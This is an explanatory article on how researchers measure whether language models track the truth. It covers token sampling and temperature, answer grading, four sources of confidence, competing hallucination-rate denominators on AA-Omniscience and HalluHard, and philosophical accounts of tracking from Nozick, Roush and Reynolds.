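# Measuring how closely language models track the truth

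## How a model's answers and confidence are recorded and marked

Truth-tracking is the degree to which a language model's answers, or its confidence in them, vary with what is true. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far, and many people now ask these programs factual questions. How much trust their answers deserve depends on the model and the question. Researchers disagree about how to measure truth-tracking.

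The main measures assess different things. A hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, while discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Proper scoring rules grade a model's confidence against the correct answers, as one might grade a weather forecaster's predictions. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Semantic entropy and consistency checks need no answer key, because they measure how much a model's answers change when someone repeats or rewords the question.

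All of these numbers are calculated from records of a question, an answer, usually a mark of right or wrong, and usually a figure for the model's confidence. Producing these records takes more decisions than one might expect.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software around the model then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer ends. Programmers mostly work with the natural logarithms of token probabilities, called logprobs. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that a logprob is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls further below 0 as the token gets less likely.

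A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might give a probability of 0.60 to Canberra, 0.30 to Sydney and 0.10 to Melbourne, if we treat each name as one token. A single answer would probably be right, but if the model were asked twenty times, about twelve answers would be Canberra, six Sydney and two Melbourne.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again:

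$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the formula squares the three probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.78 for Canberra, 0.20 for Sydney and 0.02 for Melbourne. At 2, the probabilities become more even, at 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and by convention "temperature 0" means always picking that token.

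Models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, which should in principle produce only one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This happened because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Since computer addition rounds, a different order can change the last digits of the result, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

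Each token picked becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so one early difference can change the rest of a long answer. The model's answer to a question is therefore one sample from the many answers it might have given.

### Marking the answer

A correctness label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer gets its own label, even when several answers respond to the same question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew thirty answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, so a single question could have twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. They marked each answer by comparing its text with a reference answer. This takes little compute, but "the Australian capital, Canberra" fails a strict comparison with "Canberra", so they first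 showed the model ten solved questions to get its replies into the expected form.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a software library for experiments of this kind, includes looser comparisons, such as ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between answer and reference, and a model judge, a second language model used to check whether the answer is correct in meaning. Model judges now mark the answers to many of the standard sets of factual questions, though researchers dispute how far to trust them.

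A judge grades answers by written rules, and many grades depend on how those rules are written. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, uses four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. Under the rules, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the question counts as not attempted. Anyone who wants to score answers only as 1 or 0 has to decide which score "25" gets.

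Numerical answers are hard to mark because a correct answer may be rounded. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, came with a judge whose instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, replaced that rule with an explicit range for each question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, the reference answer is 33.7738, and the judge accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

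Under the SimpleQA rules, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces them, a judge ignores hedging and marks "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" the same as "It's Sydney". A hedged answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and a hedged wrong answer is incorrect. The label omits any doubt the model expressed, so that doubt can be kept only in a separate record of confidence.

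A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know", and an abstention gets neither a 1 nor a 0. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) must grade abstentions and empty replies as not attempted, but must treat even a random guess as an attempt. How often models abstain depends partly on the instructions. Jackson and colleagues told every model that it should answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. Even so, 35 of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the other attempted 42%.

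The border between a wrong answer and an abstention is blurry. To find replies near it, Haas and colleagues ran SimpleQA's judge ten times on each reply, at a temperature of 2, and read the replies on which its grades varied most. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer is 7). The model replied that the show never gives the exact number, though he had clearly been there a long time. One can read this as a polite refusal or as a false statement about the show. Some "not attempted" marks result from the judge's failure rather than the model's reply. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* also assigns that grade automatically when the judge fails to return a usable verdict.

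### Four sources of confidence

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a particular answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which applies to the question. If a model's replies to a question vary widely, uncertainty is high regardless of which reply is considered. Researchers get confidence from four sources.

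The first is the model's own token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the question x and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p(t_1 \mid x) \times p(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \times \dots \times p(t_m \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{m-1})$$

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a comparison of 27 confidence methods for medical consultations, gives the probability of a reply as the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, even if the model is equally certain of each token. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. A common fix is to take the geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product for an answer of m tokens and is 0.9 in both cases. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines token confidence this way.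 *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) adds a correction for stock phrases. It subtracts the log probability that the model gives to the same answer when the prompt has no content, which leaves a measure of how much the question raised the answer above that baseline.

Even with these repairs, the figure applies to one string of words, not to the claim the words make. A model asked to name the first US president might put 0.5 on "Washington" and 0.4 on "George Washington". It then puts 0.9 on the man, which is higher than either figure alone. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by listing the possible answers with letters, so that the model could give any of them as a single-token letter.

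A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full answer and must state a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), which the researchers divide by 100. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tests the request with and without an instruction to reason step by step first. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* averages three stated numbers, because each is a sample and can differ from one run to the next. Some researchers don't ask for a number and instead infer one from the model's wording. In an example from Wang and Zhang, "I am not very sure" becomes 0.3. Whether any of these numbers reflects a real degree of belief is open to dispute.

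P(True) sits between the two. In the version Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model answers a question, then sees the question again with its proposed answer and chooses between (A) True and (B) False. The researchers record the probability it gives to (A), whichever option it picks. In another version, they show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

Later studies compute P(True) in ways that give different figures for the same model. Suppose a model puts 0.60 on "True", 0.20 on "False" and the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the raw probability of the "True" option, 0.60. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) pools spelling variants such as "TRUE", then compares only the two options, which gives 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* asks the true-or-false question several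 times and records the share of "True" replies instead of using token probabilities. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* changes the question to whether the information so far is sufficient to establish that the answer is the only correct one, a test that a lucky guess would fail despite being true.

The last source of confidence is agreement among samples. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, for example twenty, and counts the replies. If thirteen are Canberra and five are Sydney, Canberra gets a confidence of 13/20 = 0.65 and Sydney gets 0.25. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* records only the share of the most frequent answer. Either way, someone has to decide when two replies match, since different strings such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can both be correct answers to where Feynman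 was born.

The four sources can give different confidence values for the same answer. For "Canberra", a model could have a token probability of 0.60, a P(True) of 0.75, a sample share of 0.65 and a stated confidence of 95%. A claim about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless it specifies the source.

Researchers often can't make this choice themselves, because the companies that run the leading models restrict what outsiders can see and set. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Google has ignored the temperature setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for it in future models. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, and Amazon Web Services' page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the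 only temperature that model accepts. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported that those models return no logprobs although Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but this is a single user's report.

Without logprobs, researchers can't use token probability or P(True) in its original form. They can still use the confidence a model states as a number, the share of "True" replies when the question is repeated, and agreement among samples, since these need only the model's text. But where the temperature is fixed, nobody outside the company can adjust how much the samples vary.

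### Two models, ten questions

Consider two invented models, A and B. Each answers the same ten questions once, and neither abstains. Each gets six right and four wrong. After every answer the model states its confidence, with these results:

| | Confidence on each of the six right answers | Confidence on each of the four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.70 |

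A and B have the same score on labels alone, so any difference in how well they track the truth lies in their confidence. A is right on six questions out of ten and always states 60%, so a user can't tell from its confidence which four answers to double-check. B states lower confidence whenever it is wrong, but only as low as 70%, so a user who takes that figure at face value will keep trusting answers that are all false.

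## What a hallucination rate measures and what it leaves out

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a number of questions, but the people who publish these rates disagree about which questions to count. Some divide by all the questions asked, some by the questions the model attempted, and some by the questions it failed to answer correctly.

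Suppose an invented model gets 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and to the other 30 it replies "I don't know". Its 20 wrong answers give three different rates:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| attempted questions | 20/(50 + 20) | 29% |
| questions without a correct answer | 20/(20 + 30) | 40% |

All three rates are correct, and they are useful to different people. The 20% matters to a company that wants to put the model on its help page, because the page will give 20 wrong answers for every 100 customer questions. A customer reading one of the model's answers cares about the 29%, the chance that it is wrong. When the model doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one 40% of the time and otherwise responds that it doesn't know.

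Converting the 40% into the 20% takes one more number, the model's accuracy A, meaning the share of all questions that it gets right. If H is the rate among questions without a correct answer, then

$$\text{wrong answers as a share of all questions} = H \times (1 - A)$$

For the invented model this gives 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Working out how many wrong answers a model gives requires A as well as H.

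### How AA-Omniscience defines its scores

AA-Omniscience calculates its hallucination rate over only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues built the question set at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, tried them on models from many labs to keep the set hard, and rewrote or dropped the bad ones. For example, its question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had more than one answer, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question asking what day the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search.

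The grades (correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted) feed into three scores. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers with each grade, in that order, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer raises it, an incorrect answer lowers it by the same amount, and abstentions and partial answers don't change it, so a wrong guess scores worse than abstaining. The invented model above has an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 40% and a net score of 30.

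When the set came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

Version 1.1 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and those it had already made public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or wrong questions. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, because the questions had changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new set has 3,000 private questions, half the original number. Anyone who wants to run the test can use a new public sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

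### One test with three winners

On 1 November 2026, the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different model in first place for each score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and the second-lowest hallucination rate, at 11%.

Carbon's two figures are enough to work out how it did on the whole set. Written as a fraction, the net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers:

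$$0.54 = A - 0.11 \times (1 - A)$$

Solving this gives A = 0.65/1.11, or about 0.59. The share of wrong answers is then 0.11 × 0.41, or about 0.05. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 36 or so. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, which agrees with the derivation after allowing for rounding in the inputs.

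The same arithmetic fills the gaps for other leading models. In this table, the whole column of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 come from the formulas, and the other figures come from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
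| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but for every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer. That weighting is fair for a quiz team but makes no sense for a pharmacist, whose wrong answers can harm patients.

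The hallucination rate can also make a good trade look bad. Carbon's rate is almost three times Argon's, but Carbon gives only two or three more wrong answers and ten more right answers per 100 questions.

This order reflects one point in time. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon took the top three places in the company's broader ranking of model ability later in November.

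### How readers get the rate wrong

On 13 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate for Carbon far below 11%, citing a 7 November update to the results page. A different denominator might explain the gap, but dividing Carbon's wrong answers by all questions doesn't quite give 4.2%. The result is about 4.6%, and at least 4.3% even with every published figure rounded in the most favorable direction.

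The 4.2% figure is most likely Argon's, and the article has the wrong model. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. On 1 November that description fitted Argon, which had an accuracy of 48% and a rate that rounds to 4%. Artificial Analysis could also have changed Carbon's result from 11% to 4.2% within the week, but that would be a large change for a model that had come out days before. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, had already run a headline calling Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, when Argon's rate was lower.

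Voss does get the denominator wrong for another model, Grok 4.2. The article reports that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, but that figure is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the share of all questions must be smaller.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original version, 57% according to Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The website Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. The model therefore answered 37% of all questions incorrectly (0.86 × 0.43), or about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

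The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) compared the same 86% for GPT-5.5 with 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model, and concluded that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. That is true as a share of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, but the two models missed different numbers of questions. If GLM-5.2's accuracy were 30%, for example, it would answer 20% of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5.5 would give fewer than twice as many wrong answers.

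### Counting claims in long replies

The questions in AA-Omniscience are short and have one right answer each. A long reply can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single label for the whole reply loses a lot of information. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) counts individual claims instead.

The test starts from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The model under test answers, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three replies. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. For law, research and medicine, a judge model picks claims out of the replies, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full where it can. It then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails,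 the claim counts as a hallucination. The rate is the share of hallucinations among the claims that the judge could verify, so it is similar to the rate among attempted questions. A model gets no credit for declining to make a claim, because the missing claim is left out of the calculation.

Code needs a different method because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier, so the judge reads the whole reply. It marks the reply as a hallucination if it contains even one made-up package, import or function call. The overall HalluHard score averages the four subjects, so it mixes a rate per claim with a rate per reply.

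Without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%. With web search, the rates fell to 38.2% and 30.2%. Both models were among the strongest when the paper came out in February 2026.

Search mainly reduced invented sources. On the research questions, the share of claims that failed the check on the source itself fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Errors about content remained more common. Even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's misreported what the source contained. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. In a few cases search made hallucination rates slightly worse, as in programming, where Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

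A rate per claim also leaves out how many claims the model makes. Fan and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 on the legal questions at different levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it replies. The rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high effort. But the replies were longer at high effort, and the judge had 1,454 claims to check instead of 1,184, so the number of false claims rose from about 550 to about 650. The real increase may have been larger, because the judge took at most five claims from each reply.

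HalluHard's rates can't be ranked with AA-Omniscience's because the two tests differ in what they count, what they divide by and how obscure their questions are. It also matters whether the obscure items are real. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and research papers, and about others they had made up. The models usually did better on the made-up ones, where they were more likely to abstain. They were more likely to guess about the real ones, perhaps because they had seen traces of them in training. The same model would therefore look more careful on a test with more made-up items.

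### Hard cases

A model that refuses every question has a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. Its rate on attempted questions is undefined (0/0). Its net score is 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at launch. By November 2026 a score of 0 was 54 points behind the leader, so the net score now handles this case fairly well.

The company's broader index doesn't use the net score, so it deals less well with the model that refuses everything. Out of 100 points, it gives up to 10 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for avoiding hallucinations, calculated as 1 minus the hallucination rate. The model that refuses everything gets all 5. GPT-5, with 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate at launch, would get 3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85, slightly less than if it had refused every question.

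A hallucination rate of 0% is hard to interpret without other figures. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a rate of 0%, although it had a rate of 48% at launch. A zero could come from a model that has become very good at recognizing what it doesn't know, from one that has started refusing nearly everything, or from a fault in the test run. The model's accuracy would help to tell these apart.

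Learning new facts can raise a model's hallucination rate. A model that gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25 has a rate of 25/50 = 50%. If more training lets it correctly answer 20 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 25/30 = 83%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers. This is a reason to be careful with Fable 5.1's 69%, which is calculated over only the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly. Argon's 4% is calculated over the 52% it did not answer correctly, including many that Fable 5.1 can answer.

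A model with a low hallucination rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. In the launch results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% but gave about one wrong answer for each right one. Haiku abstained far more often, which is useful, but the answers Grok 4 gave were more likely to be right.

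The rate also doesn't reflect how wrong an answer is. On the AA-Omniscience question about coal coke, the incorrect reply of 28.0 is off by only 13%, but a reply of 2,800 would get the same grade. A near miss such as 25 gets a partial grade, but that is treated like an abstention. HalluHard has no middle grade. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim about SimpleQA that cites the right paper and is mostly accurate, but wrongly adds that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. It counts the same as a claim that cites a nonexistent paper. A lawyer checking citations can spot an invented paper in seconds by searching for its title, but has to read carefully to find a wrong detail.

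A hallucination rate also leaves out how confident a model is. Models A and B from the previous section each gave six right answers and four wrong ones, so both have a rate of 40%, whether the denominator is all questions or only attempted ones. On the AA-Omniscience definition, both have a rate of 100%, as does any model that makes mistakes and never abstains or gives a partial answer. No choice of denominator shows the difference in their confidence. Likewise, a wrong answer phrased as "I think it's 28.0, but please check" counts the same as one stated with certainty. To lower its rate, a model has to withhold the wrong answer altogether, even when a clearly marked guess would have been more useful.

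### The case for a simple rate

Counting wrong answers is still useful. A reader can understand that 5 answers in 100 were wrong without knowing any statistics. The count requires only the model's text and an answer key, so outsiders can produce it even for models whose makers hide the token probabilities. It also records errors that reach people. If a help page received 10,000 questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, Carbon would give about 460 wrong answers and Fable 5.1 about 2,200. That difference would matter more to the people handling complaints than any subtler property of the two models.

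Once a false answer has been used, the model's confidence in it often makes no difference to the harm. An invented case in a court filing does the same damage whether the model put its confidence at 95% or 55%, unless somebody saw the lower figure and acted on it. Voss's article cites a public tracker that had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers were fined more than $110,000 for briefs that included 15 nonexistent cases.

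These arguments support the rates that divide by all questions or by attempted questions. They give less support to the AA-Omniscience rate, which describes how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer. That rate can rise while the number of errors stays the same. A publisher can avoid most of the confusion by printing the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can calculate any of the three rates.

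## What it means to track the truth to a degree

Counting right and wrong answers doesn't show whether the answers depend on the facts. A model that says "yes" to every yes/no question scores well on any test where most of the correct answers are yes. To track the truth, a model has to give different answers when the facts are different. Philosophers developed this idea in the theory of knowledge, and their definitions translate fairly directly into measures for language models.

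### Nozick's conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted to explain what knowledge requires beyond a belief that happens to be true. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of part of his 1981 book, gives four conditions for a person to know a statement p:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe p.
4. If p were true, the person would believe p.

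Condition 3 rules out lucky beliefs. Suppose I have good evidence that a colleague in my office owns a Ford, so I believe that someone in the office owns one. My colleague has sold the car, but a stranger in the office owns a Ford. My belief is true, but I would still hold it if the stranger had no car.

Condition 4 goes beyond the first two by covering slightly different circumstances in which p is still true. Suppose someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report the death and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. If he had read them, he would have changed his mind like everyone else, so Nozick concludes that he doesn't know the dictator is dead.

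A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks" the truth. Both conditions apply only to circumstances close to the actual ones, so a far-fetched possibility doesn't stop someone from knowing ordinary things.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but we can apply the conditions to a model's output by replacing "believes p" with "says yes to p". Researchers have mostly used other approaches. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and none of the five uses conditions 3 and 4.

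Nozick's account has well-known problems as a definition of knowledge. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that the account lets a person know "p and q" without knowing q. Take "there is a table here and I am not dreaming". If that were false, the most likely reason would be that the table was missing, and the person would notice. But if she were dreaming, she would still believe that she wasn't. On Nozick's account, she therefore knows the whole statement but not its second half. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* adds thirteen counterexamples. These objections matter less for measurement, because tracking can be worth measuring even if it isn't the same as knowledge.

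A bigger obstacle is that each condition either holds or doesn't, which leaves no room for degrees.

### Roush's probabilities

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaced Nozick's conditionals with conditional probabilities. If b(p) means that the person believes p, the two conditions become

$$P(\text{not } b(p) \mid \text{not } p) > s \qquad P(b(p) \mid p) > t$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". The thresholds s and t depend on how costly each kind of error is to whoever is judging the person. Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's earlier book of that name, gives both thresholds there as 0.95.

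Roush's main reason for the change is that nobody has a good rule for which circumstances count as "close". If you are looking at a tree, a freak cosmic ray could vaporize it and then take its place, looking exactly like a tree. Physically, that world is more similar to ours than one in which landscapers have dug up the tree and driven it away. Yet the landscapers seem relevant to whether you know there is a tree, and the cosmic ray doesn't. Roush explains this difference by counting every possibility in proportion to how likely it is.

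She also counts people as knowing things they don't track, if those things follow from what they do know. This is her answer to problems like the table and the dream.

Arló-Costa objects that Roush never settles whose probabilities these are. He also argues that "given that p is false" means something different from "if p were false", so she has changed the subject. This is a serious objection in philosophy, but the change mostly helps someone testing a language model, who can estimate the probabilities by counting the model's answers to true and false statements. Whose probabilities they are then depends on who chose the statements.

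### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a model must affirm or reject each of 100 statements, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. An always-yes model affirms all 100. A selective model affirms 64 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones.

The hit rate H is the share of true statements that a model affirms, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that it affirms. Roush's conditions require H to be above t and 1 − F to be above s.

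| | Always-yes model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | (64 + 16)/100 = 80% |
| Hit rate H | 80/80 = 1.0 | 64/80 = 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate F | 20/20 = 1.0 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Gap, H − F | 0 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "yes", H/F | 1 | 4 |

The likelihood ratio shows how much a "yes" should change a reader's confidence in a statement. Before either model answers, the odds that the statement is true are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A "yes" from the selective model multiplies the odds by 4, making them 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A "yes" from the always-yes model multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

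A "no" from the selective model has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, which lowers the odds that the statement is true to 1 to 1. The model rejects 16 true statements and 16 false ones, so a statement it rejects is as likely to be true as false. Neither model comes near Roush's threshold of 0.95 on both conditions.

With 50 true and 50 false statements of the same difficulty, the always-yes model's accuracy would fall to 50%, while the selective model's would stay at 80%. Neither model's hit rate or false-alarm rate would change.

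The gap and the likelihood ratio can rank models differently. A model that affirms 48 of the 80 true statements and none of the 20 false ones has a gap of 0.6 and an infinite likelihood ratio, because its "yes" is always right. A model that affirms all 80 true statements and 8 of the false ones also has a gap of 0.6, but its likelihood ratio is only 2.5. The first model would suit an editor who prints whatever it affirms, while the second would suit a researcher who wants to miss no true statements and will check everything the model affirms.

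### Readiness to say yes

Both H and F rise when a model becomes readier to say yes, even if it is no better at telling true from false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that a model has some amount of evidence for each statement and says yes when the evidence passes a cutoff. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies its standard formulas to language models:

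$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a share into a distance from the center of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart the evidence for true and false statements is. The criterion c is the cutoff's position, and a positive c means the model is biased toward answering no. The selective model has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. The formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for true and false statements, which may not be the case.

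Small changes to a prompt can move the cutoff a long way. In tests where models judged texts, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options shifted c by 0.78 on average but d′ by only 0.16. If the selective model's cutoff moved by 0.78 toward "yes", its hit rate would rise to 0.95 and its false-alarm rate to 0.48. Its accuracy on the 100 statements would rise from 80% to 86%, which on its own would look like an improvement, but the likelihood ratio of its "yes" would fall from 4 to 2.

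In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed five models street photographs with claimed locations, some true and some false, and asked whether each photograph was taken within 150 meters of the claimed location. No model reached a d′ of 1, which is about what a model would get by accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Ranking the models by accuracy gave the reverse of their order by d′, because they differed so much in how readily they accepted claims. The models also stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 83.8% of the false claims they accepted.

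### Strength and reach

The question "How well does this model track the truth?" can therefore be about the share of its claims that are true, how strongly its answers depend on the truth, or how far that dependence holds in new conditions.

Roush discusses reach in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*. Socrates suggested that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveler there as well as knowledge would. Roush replies that the traveler might meet someone who argues for the wrong road, or find the road closed. She describes belief as a game in which a player gains 2 points for believing p when it is true. When p is false, the player loses 1 point for believing it and gains 3 for not believing it. While p stays true, a player who always believes it and a player who tracks it both gain 2 points a round. Once p becomes false, the player who always believes it loses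 1 point a round, while the player who tracks it gains 3.

A test score measures only how a model did on that test. The selective model's gap of 0.6 could fall to zero on questions about another country, or when a user disagrees with it, and we could not predict this from the original 100 answers.

### Reynolds on tools and records

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a language model on its own is the wrong thing to assess. He first notes that the same sentence can have very different support. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated instrument whose logs and checks would expose a mistake, or from a model that writes 3.2 because lab reports tend to contain such numbers. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the instrument's reading depends on the sample.

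Many of the ways facts can correct an answer depend on things outside the model, such as documents, search tools, calculators, sensors and human reviewers. So Reynolds attributes truth-tracking to what he calls an arrangement, which is the model together with whatever prompts, tools, records and checkers are active for a given task.

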